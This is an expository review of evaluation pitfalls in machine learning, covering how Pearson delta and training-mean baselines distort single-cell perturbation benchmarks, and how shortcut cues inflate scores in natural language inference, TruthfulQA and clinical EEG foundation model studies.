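Many papers in this field use a correlation called Pearson delta. It subtracts the control profile from both the prediction and the measurement, and correlates the two sets of changes across genes:

Pearson delta = r(ŷ − y_∅, y − y_∅)

Without the subtraction, the metric is almost useless, because some genes are always far more active than others. In *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction*, Csendes, Sanz and colleagues (2025) found that every model's raw correlation was above 0.95. Their Pearson delta scores separate the models better. The random forests in the table are classical models that average many decision trees, and each forest received a different description of the perturbed gene.

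| Model | Adamson | Norman | Replogle K562 | Replogle RPE1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mean | 0.711 | 0.557 | 0.373 | 0.628 |
| scGPT, fine-tuned | 0.641 | 0.554 | 0.327 | 0.596 |
| scFoundation, fine-tuned | 0.552 | 0.459 | 0.269 | 0.471 |
| Random forest, scGPT's gene descriptions | 0.727 | 0.583 | 0.421 | 0.635 |
| Random forest, Gene Ontology features | 0.739 | 0.586 | 0.480 | 0.648 |

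The training mean beat both pretrained models on all four datasets, though its lead over scGPT on the Norman data was negligible. The random forest with Gene Ontology features beat the mean. The random forest that used scGPT's gene descriptions also beat fine-tuned scGPT on every dataset, so scGPT's predictions made poor use of the information in its weights.

scGPT did beat the training mean on the 20 genes that changed most in each perturbation. But these often included the perturbed gene itself, and nobody needs a model to know that repressing a gene lowers its expression. When Csendes and colleagues removed that gene, scGPT's score fell.

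Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, trained ten copies of GEARS and scGPT on each of three datasets. On Pearson delta, the training mean beat GEARS by 0.07 and scGPT by 0.10 on average. On the 20 most changed genes, scGPT beat the training mean by 0.04, but the difference was not statistically significant. They then adjusted the training mean by setting the perturbed gene's own expression to zero if the experiment repressed it, and to twice its average if the experiment activated it. With this adjustment, which is based on common knowledge, the training mean outperformed both deep models.

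Wong and colleagues also report a score on which the training mean does badly. For each perturbation, they sorted all of a method's predictions by similarity to the measured profile and noted where the prediction for that perturbation came in the list. A perfect method scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. The training mean makes the same prediction every time, so it always scores 0.5.

### How a shared shift raises the mean's score

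The two results are compatible if most perturbations change cells in much the same way. Many kinds of damage trigger the same stress response in cells or stop them from dividing. Biologists may also have chosen genes with related functions, as in the Adamson dataset, where the genes all affect one compartment of the cell. The average perturbed cell then looks much like any particular perturbed cell and quite unlike a control.

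This invented example has three measured genes and three test perturbations. The numbers are changes from the control profile, and the training mean happens to equal the average of the three test perturbations.

| Perturbation | Measured change | Training mean | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, −2, −3 | 4, −1, −3 | 7, −4, −3 |
| B | 4, 0, −4 | 4, −1, −3 | 4, 2, −6 |
| C | 3, −1, −2 | 4, −1, −3 | 1, −1, 0 |

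The model correctly predicts the direction in which each perturbation differs from the average but makes every difference three times too large. For A, the measured profile differs from the average by (1, −1, 0), and the model's prediction differs from it by (3, −3, 0).

| Score | Training mean | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error per perturbation (lower is better) | 2 | 8 |
| Pearson delta, average | 0.98 | 0.89 |
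| Closest measured profile is the right one | Three-way tie | 3 out of 3 |
| Correlation after subtracting the average perturbed profile | 0 by convention | 1.00 |

The training mean beats the model on squared error and Pearson delta. But it is equally far from A, B and C, so a biologist could learn nothing from it about how the three differ. Each of the model's predictions is much closer to the right profile (a squared distance of 8) than to either wrong one (26).

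This doesn't make the training mean's win on squared error meaningless. Let e be the true difference between a perturbation's profile and the training mean, and d the difference that the model predicts. If we multiply the predicted difference by a factor α, the squared error becomes

|e|² − 2α(e·d) + α²|d|²

where the training mean's error is |e|². Whenever e·d is positive on average over the perturbations, a small enough α makes the total error lower than the training mean's. In the example, α = 1/3 makes it zero. A model that loses to the training mean on squared error therefore either has no useful information about particular perturbations or combines it with errors that are larger. Developers could tune α on validation data, and a loss shows that something in the model's output needs this kind of repair.

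In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) measured such shifts, which they call systematic variation, in ten real datasets. Their measure is the cosine of the angle between each perturbation's change and the average change, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The average cosine was 0.76 in the Adamson dataset, 0.50 in Norman's and 0.32 in Replogle's K562 data, far below the 0.98 of the invented example. Across the ten datasets, systematic variation correlated with Pearson delta at 0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS, so a high score on one of these datasets reflects the dataset as much as the model.

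In RPE1 cells, part of the shift came from the cell cycle. Viñas Torné and colleagues found 46% of perturbed cells in G1, the resting and growth phase before DNA copying, but only 25% of controls. Many of the perturbations destabilise the chromosomes, which makes RPE1 cells stop dividing. When the team removed perturbed cells until the two groups had similar proportions in each phase, the Pearson delta scores fell. The shift is a real biological effect, but a model can predict it without knowing which gene was perturbed.

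Csendes and colleagues reached a similar explanation by comparing perturbations. In the Adamson data, the changes from two perturbations typically had a correlation of 0.66, and their Gene Ontology model beat the training mean by only 0.028. In Replogle's K562 data, the typical correlation was 0.12 and the model's lead was 0.107. A good model has more room to outperform the training mean when a dataset's perturbations are more varied.

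Pearson delta can also be inflated when there is no true shift. Nicol, Shivakumar and Irizarry (2026), in *Spurious correlation inflates performance in single-cell perturbation prediction*, point out that it subtracts the same control average from both the predicted and the measured expression. If that average is too high for some gene by chance, the predicted and measured changes are both too low, so they correlate for no biological reason. The effect is worst when there are few control cells. When Nicol et al. used a separate half of the controls for each subtraction, scores on published datasets fell substantially.

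### Changing the reference, then changing the weights

*Systema* replaces the control profile in Pearson delta with the average of the perturbed profiles, as in the last row of the invented example. With this reference, Viñas Torné and colleagues found that every method scored low on unseen single-gene perturbations, with scGPT marginally ahead throughout. They also measured centroid accuracy, which is how often a prediction is closer to the measured profile of the correct perturbation than to those of other perturbations. On average, the models barely exceeded the training mean. scGPT did best overall, and was particularly good at recognising the effects of disrupting ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins.

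The corrected metric therefore removes the training mean's advantage, but the models still show little skill. Viñas Torné and colleagues also did not include the linear model, so scGPT narrowly beat only a trivial predictor and two other deep networks.

For pairs of genes, they tested a baseline that averages the two single-perturbation profiles instead of adding their effects. When both single perturbations are in the training set, averaging and adding get the same score on the ordinary Pearson delta, because correlation ignores the overall size of the predicted effects. With the new reference, the averaging baseline was still among the best methods for pairs with at least one gene seen in training, alongside GEARS and scGPT. The objection to the training mean hardly applies to these baselines, since they make a different prediction for each pair, so the additive baseline's win over seven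 deep models is harder to dismiss than the training mean's performance.

Changing the reference also doesn't affect squared error, because subtracting the prediction from the measurement cancels out the control profile. In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) object to squared error for a separate reason, which they call signal dilution. Most perturbations meaningfully change only a few of the thousands of genes. The training mean is nearly right for the rest, and the many small errors on those genes can outweigh large errors on the few that matter.

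Their best evidence is a positive control called the technical duplicate. They split the cells that received one perturbation into two halves and used one half's average to predict the other's. Because this prediction is a real measurement of the right perturbation, it should score better than the training mean on a sensible metric. On Replogle's data, it scored worst of all the predictors on ordinary squared error.

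The training average can win because it contains less noise. Suppose a perturbation shifts a gene's expression by 0.1, and the expression varies between cells with a standard deviation of 1. Mejia and colleagues had 32 cells in each half. The average of 32 cells has a random error with variance 1/32, or about 0.031, so predicting one half's average from the other's gives an expected squared error of about 0.062. The average of many thousands of perturbed cells has almost no random error. It misses the shift, which adds 0.01 to the 0.031 from the half being predicted, so its expected squared error is about 0.041. The blogger ekernf01, in *Mean squared error for estimates of differential expression*, describes this as a general trade-off, in which squared error can favour a wrong model that makes better use of noisy data over a truer one.

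Mejia and colleagues propose to weight the genes:

WMSE = Σ w_i (y_i − ŷ_i)²

The weight w_i is large if gene i responds differently to this perturbation than to the others, and the weights add up to 1. The paper also defines a weighted R², which measures how much of the difference from the average perturbed profile a model explains. Its maximum is 1, and the training mean cannot score above 0. With these metrics, the predictors ranked in a sensible order, with the control profile at the bottom, the training mean above it and the technical duplicate at the top.

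Mejia and colleagues then retrained GEARS to minimise the weighted error. On Norman's pairs, its median weighted R² rose from −0.068 to 0.555. The improvement is large, but they did not report a score on the same scale for the additive baseline, the strongest simple method for pairs, so it doesn't show that GEARS had overtaken that baseline. On unseen single genes in Replogle's data, the gain was smaller, and the retrained model beat the training mean only on the 5% of perturbations that changed the most genes. *Needles in the Haystack*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, reports that a similar training signal improved several families of models, even on metrics not used in training.

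In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested 13 metrics on 14 datasets, calling a metric well calibrated if it clearly separated positive from negative controls. Squared error and the ordinary Pearson delta often failed this test, while weighted and rank-based metrics passed consistently. On the metrics that passed, the deep models beat the training mean, the control profile and linear baselines, and sometimes also the additive baseline.

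*Diversity by Design* comes mostly from employees of Shift Bioscience, and one of its other authors also co-authored scGPT. Shift Bioscience (2025) also announced the later study, and promotes such models as a way to find drug targets. This is a reason to want confirmation from others, but not to reject the argument about noise, which anyone can check.

*Signal, Bounds, and Baselines*, a 2026 study, did not confirm the result. It also weights or selects the genes that respond and calibrates its metrics against reference points. On seven datasets, deep models, including pretrained ones, still often failed to meaningfully surpass simple linear baselines. Both studies calibrate their metrics, so calibration alone can't determine which models perform better. The choice of datasets, models and baselines must matter too, and a well-built linear model is harder to beat than the training average.

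### Do the 2026 benchmarks settle it?

In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on six datasets of single-gene perturbations. The pitfall affects metrics based on which genes a perturbation significantly changes. Many models predict one profile per perturbation, but the experiment measures many cells, so evaluation software copies the predicted profile once for each cell. It then runs a statistical test against the controls that treats the copies as independent measurements. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, the test statistic is 7.6 times as large as with a single copy.

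As a result, the test called 67% of all predicted changes significant. Even for the average control profile, which predicts no effect, it called 69% of changes significant. Precision, one of the metrics, depends on how many genes the test calls significant. When Panagopoulos and colleagues scored thousands of genes instead of the 50 most changed, a different method had the best precision in 87% of cases.

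They therefore based their comparison on at most 200 genes. The table leaves out precision and multiplies all values by 100.

| Method | Squared error (lower is better) | Pearson delta | Overlap in most changed genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (average control) | 14.59 | 33.23 | 4.69 |
| Training mean | 12.40 | 48.92 | 6.65 |
| Linear model of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | 14.31 | 47.70 | 6.09 |
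| GEARS | 16.53 | 45.21 | 6.33 |
| Random forest, scFoundation's gene descriptions | 11.77 | 51.92 | 7.10 |
| Random forest, Gene Ontology features | 12.68 | 54.77 | 7.19 |

The training mean still beats GEARS on all three metrics, and here it beats the linear model as well. But both random forests beat the training mean on most metrics, so knowing which gene the biologists perturbed does help. The forest with scFoundation's descriptions is the only method in the table that beats the training mean on all three, which suggests that pretraining on ordinary cells produced something useful. The table has no matching forest with random gene descriptions, so we can't tell from it how much the pretraining helped.

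These results do little to settle the argument over metrics, because Panagopoulos and colleagues still measured changes from the controls. The no-change baseline's correlation of 0.33 looks suspicious, because a prediction of no change has no pattern to correlate with anything. The score may come from the chance differences in control cells that Nicol, Shivakumar and Irizarry describe. The comparison also doesn't include fine-tuned versions of scGPT or scFoundation, and Panagopoulos and colleagues list fine-tuning as future work.

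*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and three simple baselines on data from seven studies, including drugs and unfamiliar cell types. The complex models did not consistently beat the simple ones on broad trends in expression, and no method predicted the details well. For pairs whose two genes had both appeared in training, fewer than 20% of the 50 genes that each model predicted would change most were among the 50 that actually changed most. In blood cells from unfamiliar donors, all given the same single perturbation, all nine methods had correlations above 0.9, but this overlap was only about 35%.

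*VCBench* also gives the clearest evidence that squared error can improve while the recovery of affected genes gets worse. When Mao and colleagues chose test genes unlike those in training, the average squared error fell by about 10%, but the overlap also fell, by 23%. For new drugs, two of the better methods predicted the direction of change correctly for about 81% of the affected genes, but predicted changes less than a third of the real size. A simple additive model got the overall size about right but the direction right only 49% of the time. Someone choosing a drug target would therefore prefer a different model from someone estimating a dose.

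This supports the complaint that a single metric can mislead, but not the claim that deep models win once the metric is right. *VCBench* also can't repeat the comparison that started the dispute, because its three baselines are small trained models rather than the training mean.

*The Delta Gap* (2026) also reports that a linear baseline beat all the deep models it tested on Replogle's data, where GEARS had a correlation of only 0.076 with the measured changes. It estimates an upper limit on performance by using the real test result to find the most similar training perturbations, then averaging them. This average had a correlation of 0.592 with the measured changes, while the best realistic version of the search reached 0.211. The upper limit is somewhat optimistic because the search can match noise in the test result, but the gap suggests that the training data contain useful information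 that current methods can't find.

Part of the success of simple baselines may also come from how researchers filter the data. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen looked at yes-or-no versions of the task, such as whether a gene's expression goes up or down. A baseline that predicts each gene's most common answer was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated benchmarks, but did far worse on the full data.

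In the Virtual Cell Challenge, a public competition in 2025, entrants could tune whatever they liked. Lapierre, a participant, reports in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that simple models trained on averaged profiles did very well, and that the winner combined features from such profiles with the pretrained model scFoundation. Lapierre's own more elaborate networks never beat a simple regression. The winning entry suggests that a pretrained model can be useful as one component, even if it loses when used alone.

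### Correction or rescue?

Replacing a metric after one's models have lost on it invites suspicion. In *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) answer the critics partly with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. They accept that systematic effects raise the training mean's score on Pearson delta, but note that every alternative has drawbacks. If the perturbed average is the reference, it is unclear what a good baseline would be. Scoring only the genes that changed most leaves out all the negative examples, so a model could predict large changes in unaffected genes without penalty.

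Whichever model wins, a metric is a poor measure of perturbation-specific effects if it rates a real repeat of the experiment below an average over unrelated perturbations. To that extent, changing the old metrics fixes a real flaw. But the change would bias the benchmark if researchers chose, from the many possible weights, references and gene sets, the ones that put the deep models ahead.

*AmbiModBench* (2026) shows how to test a metric without involving any model. It mixes the average response m with independent replicate data q for the right perturbation:

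prediction = (1 − a)m + aq

At a = 0 the prediction contains nothing specific to the perturbation, and at a = 1 it is a real measurement. A metric that is sensitive to specific effects should improve as a increases. The benchmark also shuffles the genes within the replicate data to test whether a score depends on matching changes to the right genes. Researchers could run such a test and fix the metric before scoring any models.

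The baselines also need the same opportunities for adjustment as the models. Mejia and colleagues trained GEARS on the weighted error, while the training mean had nothing to tune. A linear model fitted with the same weights would show whether the gain came from the deep network or from training on the quantity being scored. A fair comparison would also allow both the models and the baselines to use the scaling factor α from the earlier calculation.

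Even a well-calibrated metric only compares expression profiles, and biologists usually want the profiles for something else. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review by Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026), argues that a representation is only as good as it is useful in practice. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze suggest predicting outcomes such as how fast cells multiply or how strongly they contract. Neither side designed its metric around such outcomes, so a win on them would be harder to dismiss.

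Viñas Torné and colleagues tried something close to this. They used each method's predicted profiles to classify unseen perturbations in K562 cells by whether they cause high or low chromosomal instability. scGPT reached an AUROC of 0.73, and no other method was substantially above chance. This is probably the best evidence that scGPT learned something specific about the perturbations. The evidence would be stronger if the labels came from a separate experiment and the comparison included a linear model.

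The deep models did poorly in a different practical test. Alwani and Wang, in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, fed the predictions of four models, including Geneformer and a 2025 model called STATE, into algorithms that infer which genes control which others. The models exaggerated the effects of perturbations, which made the inferred networks worse. The model in the invented example also exaggerates effects, but that didn't make perturbations harder to tell apart. Effect sizes matter for inferring gene networks, so a metric that ignores them would not have revealed the problem.

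## Can a task be solved by cues it was not meant to test?

In the gene experiments, a model could score well by predicting a shift that most perturbations share, regardless of which gene the biologists had switched off. Similarly, the inputs in many datasets contain shortcuts, which are cues that predict the labels but aren't what the task's designers wanted to test. Shortcuts are often easy to learn, and once a model has learned one, learning more may add little to its score.

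In an invented example, a hospital has EEG recordings from equal numbers of patients and healthy people. It recorded 90% of the patients on an old machine and 90% of the healthy people on a new one. The machines hum at different frequencies, so a small network that learns only the hum is right 90% of the time. A large pretrained model learns the hum too, along with a real sign of the disease that is right 80% of the time on either machine. When the two cues disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 that the hum is right, so the large model is most accurate if it always follows the hum, and it also scores 90%. Its AUROC is higher (0.95 against 0.90) because it can be more confident when the cues agree, but a leaderboard based on accuracy would show a tie. On new recordings from a single machine, the hum would be the same for everyone, so both models would score 50%. If researchers retrained them on such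 recordings, the large model could use the real sign and score 80%, while the small network would stay at 50%.

A tie can also mean that the task is legitimately easy. A word-count network came close to BERT at sorting news into eight topics, and the word "wheat" is a good reason to file a story under wheat. To tell the two situations apart, researchers need to know what the task is for and how people collected the data. Collecting new data in a different way also helps, because "wheat" would still identify stories about wheat, but the hum would be useless in a hospital with one machine.

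### Classifiers that never see the premise

The classic test for shortcuts comes from natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis was that at least three people were on the dock, the neutral one was that she was helping to provide for her family, and the contradiction was that she was not taking money for the sticks.

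Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of adjacent words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, also used only the hypotheses, but with a recurrent network and on ten datasets. Such classifiers are partial-input baselines because they receive only part of the input.

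| Dataset | Most common answer, accuracy % | Hypothesis only, Gururangan and colleagues | Hypothesis only, Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (3 labels) | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, same genres as training (3 labels) | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, other genres (3 labels) | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |
| SPR (2 labels) | 65.4 | not tested | 86.6 |
| SICK (3 labels) | 56.9 | not tested | 56.9 |

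The hypothesis alone roughly doubled the score on SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues traced this to the crowd workers' habits. Workers often wrote contradictions by adding words like "nobody" or "never", and neutral sentences by adding a purpose or a cause. Length was also a cue, since half of the neutral hypotheses had at least nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since the example they gave of an entailed sentence used "animals" and "outdoors", which then became typical of entailed sentences in the data.

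The network that Poliak and colleagues trained beat the most common answer on six of the ten datasets. On SPR it also beat the best published result (80.6%), which came from a model given both sentences. Some of this success may come from knowledge of the world rather than a shortcut in the usual sense. For example, one SPR hypothesis is about whether a judge was aware of dismissing something, and a reader can guess the answer because people usually know what they are doing. Poliak and colleagues distinguish such knowledge, which may be a legitimate part of understanding language, from statistical quirks of a dataset, but an accuracy score can't show which of the two a model used.

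A partial-input baseline also can't show whether other models use the cue, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out. Gururangan and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by splitting the SNLI test set into examples their partial-input classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They conclude that the models rely heavily on the cues. This is plausible, but the second group may also contain more examples that are hard for other reasons. A more direct test changes the cue but not the correct answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* does this with language models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It moves a cue within the record of the agent's actions and leaves the error in place, so if the judge's answer changes, the cue must be responsible.

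*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) finds that hypothesis-only classifiers do well on data written by language models, as they do on data written by crowd workers. These classifiers do poorly on the benchmark *Adversarial NLI* (2019). But in two of its three rounds, a strong pretrained model that saw both sentences did not do much better, so a benchmark without an obvious shortcut can still be too hard to distinguish between models.

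### TruthfulQA without the questions

TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. In its original multiple-choice version, each question had one correct answer and four or five wrong ones. In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could find many of the correct answers from the options alone. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) describes the main rule as picking the odd one out. Another rule eliminates options that paraphrase each other. Suppose the options are "You go blind", "You lose your sight", "Your eyesight fails" and "Nothing happens". The first three mean the same thing and only one option can be correct, so the answer must be the fourth.

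In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), the team that built the benchmark responded with a version that has only two options per question. The team picked each wrong answer by hand to capture the misconception while matching the correct answer's format and length where possible. It recommends the new version but thinks past results are probably valid. Models that exploited the extra options should have scored higher on the original set, but nearly all models scored higher with two options.

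This argument excludes heavy use of the rules but not moderate use, because a guess is also more likely to be right with two options than with five. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options and 68% with five. If the rules gave it the answers to a quarter of the questions it didn't know, its five-option score would rise to 76%, still below its two-option score of 80%.

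Removing the extra options did not remove every cue. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion weights on the answer options alone, and it picked the correct one 83% of the time on the new version. Some of that accuracy may come from real knowledge, since a pretrained model can recognise a true statement without seeing the question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier with no such knowledge, a logistic regression on six features of each answer, such as its length, number of negations and amount of hedging. It reached 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Most of the signal came from negation. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

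Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that even this cue is partly legitimate, because "no" is often the right response to a question about a myth. But it is a problem when a model learns the style instead of the facts. To test this, they made 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and extra length, and the true answer was a plain positive statement. They trained linear probes on TruthfulQA, using the frozen representations of nine pretrained models. The probe on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in only 26.7% of the new pairs, far below chance, so it had learned the wrong cue. On 131 ordinary factual pairs, it was right 63.4% of the time. Some other probes were above chance on both sets. These results don't show that a language model answering the questions directly would make the same mistake.

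### Four checks on clinical EEG

Shortcuts are harder to spot in EEG because a person can't see from a recording which cue a model used. Zare used a negative-control protocol for clinical EEG to test five frozen pretrained models: LaBraM, CBraMod, REVE, EEGMamba and BIOT.

As part of the protocol, Zare trained a logistic regression on each model's representations to predict which of two datasets a recording came from. One dataset has 88 people with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or neither, and the other, CAUEEG, has 1,187 usable recordings from a hospital in Seoul. The AUROC was 1.000 for all five models, even when Zare used equal numbers from each dataset. It fell to between 0.488 and 0.506 when Zare shuffled the dataset labels, so the classifier couldn't fit just any labels. If researchers pooled these datasets and most of the dementia patients came from one of them, a model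 could predict the diagnosis by recognising the dataset.

Some of this separation may come from preprocessing. Zare rescaled the recordings in the smaller dataset but left the Korean ones in volts, so the Korean values were tiny. REVE's AUROC stayed above 0.999 after differences in scale and in high frequencies were removed, but this check was not run on the other models. The datasets also differ in equipment, population and diagnoses, and the test can't show which of these differences matters. Each of Zare's diagnostic tasks uses a single dataset, so dataset identity can't explain those scores.

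The next check shuffles the diagnoses and retrains the probe. If the score stays high, something is wrong with the procedure, such as a probe with so many inputs that it can fit anything. For REVE on seizure detection, the average AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.502 over 100 shuffles. For BIOT on Alzheimer's disease against healthy controls, it fell from 0.836 to 0.503. REVE's result on Alzheimer's against frontotemporal dementia was less secure. In a version with one averaged representation per person, REVE scored 0.670, and nine of the 100 shuffles did at least as well. Passing this check doesn't rule out a shortcut, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every cue, including unintended ones such as the hum of a machine.

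Zare then replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, which can give useful features through the architecture alone. The table also includes the best result from logistic regression on classical features. In the last row, both the classical and the pretrained scores instead use the best of three simple classifiers in the main comparison.

| Task | Model | Pretrained weights, AUROC | Random weights | Classical features |
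|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or not, 23 children | REVE | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.835 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | REVE | 0.767 | 0.574 | 0.671 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.633 | 0.671 |
| Normal, mild impairment or dementia (CAUEEG) | REVE | 0.568 | 0.667 | 0.734 |

The random score in the CAUEEG row comes from a separate set of splits, on which pretrained REVE scored 0.570.

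The contrast between the first two rows is the most informative part of the protocol. BIOT has the higher score and passed the shuffling check, but its pretrained weights added only 0.001 over a single copy with random weights. REVE's weights added 0.102 on seizures. A stronger classical classifier reached 0.739 on seizures, which reduces REVE's lead over classical features to 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 11.2. With only 23 patients, the evidence for an advantage is uncertain, but it does not show that there is none. Zare also rescaled every four-second window before extracting the classical features. This removed the size of the signal, which is a legitimate cue because seizures can produce very large waves.

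CAUEEG is an external cohort in the sense that it is outside the benchmarks usually used for these models. Zare still trained and tested each diagnostic probe within it, so the result doesn't show whether a classifier trained elsewhere would work in Korea. Classical features scored 0.734, and the five pretrained models scored between 0.527 and 0.677. The scale of the recordings complicates this result too. Several classical features measure each frequency band's share of total power, which is the same in volts or microvolts, but the frozen models' pretraining data may not have included such small values. This could also be why REVE did better with random weights.

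The classical features may also have benefited from a shortcut. Some patients have several recordings, and a classifier trained on one of them can recognise the patient instead of the disease in another. When Zare removed the 65 known overlapping recordings from a test set of 237, the classical features still beat REVE, by 0.717 to 0.565. Their lead was about five points larger with the overlap included, so some of that larger lead may have come from recognising patients.

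Zare credits a pretrained model only if it beats the best classical features, the paired uncertainty interval for the difference excludes zero, its pretraining included no related data, and it beats controls with random weights and with shuffled labels. No model met all four conditions on any task. Zare set the conditions after seeing the results, and they are strict for datasets this small.

### When the small network uses the shortcut

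A task-specific network trains all its weights on the labels, so it can learn to use whatever predicts them. In the hospital example, if the large model's frozen representation had discarded the hum, the small baseline network would beat it by 90% to 80% because of the shortcut.

Something like this may happen in motor imagery, where a cue on a screen tells the person which movement to imagine. If the cue is an arrow, the person may also look in its direction, and scalp electrodes pick up eye movements. A model could then identify the imagined movement from the person's gaze. Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAtlas*, tried to remove such signals by dropping the first second after the cue and keeping only frequencies between 4 and 40 Hz, which include the 8–30 Hz rhythms of imagined movement. Most of the frozen EEG models scored significantly above chance on motor imagery before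 filtering, but not afterwards.

Kontras and colleagues also trained EEGNet, a small network, from scratch on 18 datasets covering motor imagery and other tasks, and compared it with the best frozen pretrained model on each. EEGNet won on 13 datasets without filtering, but on only nine when the data were filtered to suit each type of task, with the pretrained models winning the other nine. Much of EEGNet's lead therefore depended on signals that the filters removed.

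Those signals weren't necessarily shortcuts, as three of the datasets show:

| Dataset | EEGNet, unfiltered, balanced accuracy | Best pretrained, unfiltered | EEGNet, filtered | Best pretrained, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BI2013a (responses to single events) | 0.770 | 0.562 | 0.760 | 0.558 |
| EEGMat (mental arithmetic) | 0.524 | 0.681 | 0.499 | 0.697 |
| Nakanishi2015 (responses to flickering lights) | 0.917 | 0.313 | 0.088 | 0.309 |

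On Nakanishi2015, EEGNet fell from nearly perfect to about chance after filtering, while the frozen model's score barely changed. The filter for flickering-light tasks removed only low frequencies and should have kept the responses to the flicker. EEGNet's drop is therefore more likely due to a failure in its training or in data processing than to the loss of a shortcut. EEGNet also scored only 0.063 on the filtered Kim2025 dataset, compared with 0.489 for the best pretrained model. Without these two datasets, EEGNet would still lead nine to seven after filtering. The comparison also favours the pretrained models because it uses the best of many on each dataset.

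On motor imagery, filtering also left the models with a shorter stretch of signal, which may have contained some of the imagined movement. A better test would be a partial-input baseline for EEG, which would record eye movements separately and check how well they alone predict the labels.

### Why failing to find a shortcut proves little

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an artificial dataset that passes every partial-input test and is still trivial to solve. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The pair of code words determines the label:

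| Code word in premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word predicts the label on its own. In the extreme case, where the dataset has only these nine combinations, a classifier that sees one part gets a third of the answers right, while one that sees both parts can get them all right without understanding the sentences.

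Real data contain weaker versions of this. On SNLI, a BERT classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% from both sentences. When Feng and colleagues gave it the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6% and correctly classified 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. For instance, it learned that a boy is probably not crying if the premise ends in "camera", presumably because people in photographs tend to smile.

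A search for such cues can also fail because the classifier is too weak or looks at the wrong features. Namjoo and colleagues removed pairs from TruthfulQA until their six features had an AUROC of only 0.528, but they warn that other features might still reveal the answers. HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, is an example of this risk. Language models could answer up to 70% of it from the options alone, so another team released a cleaned subset called GoldenSwag, on which models prompted in the same way did worse. But when Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the options instead of prompting it, it reached 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag.

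## When do pretrained models beat strong baselines?

Pretrained models have clear wins over strong baselines, though small networks and simple rules have won many comparisons too. Pretrained models did better in a large EEG benchmark from September 2026 and on satellite tasks that have few labels or use wavelengths outside the visible range. Some of these wins conflict with less favourable results in the same field, partly because of how researchers trained and tuned the models.

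### EEG-Arena

*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 pretrained models with 25 supervised baselines on 57 tasks from 23 datasets. Its benchmark, EEG-Arena, covers sleep, motor imagery, emotion, clinical problems and three other areas. All but one of the baselines are neural networks, and many are specialised, such as DeepSleepNet for sleep. The rankings exclude any result where a model's pretraining data overlapped with the test dataset.

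The benchmark ranks the models on each task and averages the ranks separately for bipolar recordings, in which each channel is the voltage difference between two electrodes, and for all other recordings. Pretrained models had the best average ranks in both groups, and their lead was clearer on the non-bipolar recordings, where REVE, ST-EEGFormer, LEAD and HEAR did particularly well. Six of the benchmark's seven authors also developed HEAR, but a different team developed REVE, which ranked first. Each model's average covers only the tasks it can run, and a model can get a good average rank by beating others very narrowly on many tasks.

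The stronger evidence comes from a control in which Chen and colleagues trained ten of the models from scratch on 2% to 100% of the training set. With all the labels, pretraining improved all ten models, by 8.2 points on average. With 2% of the labels, the average gain was only 0.4 points.

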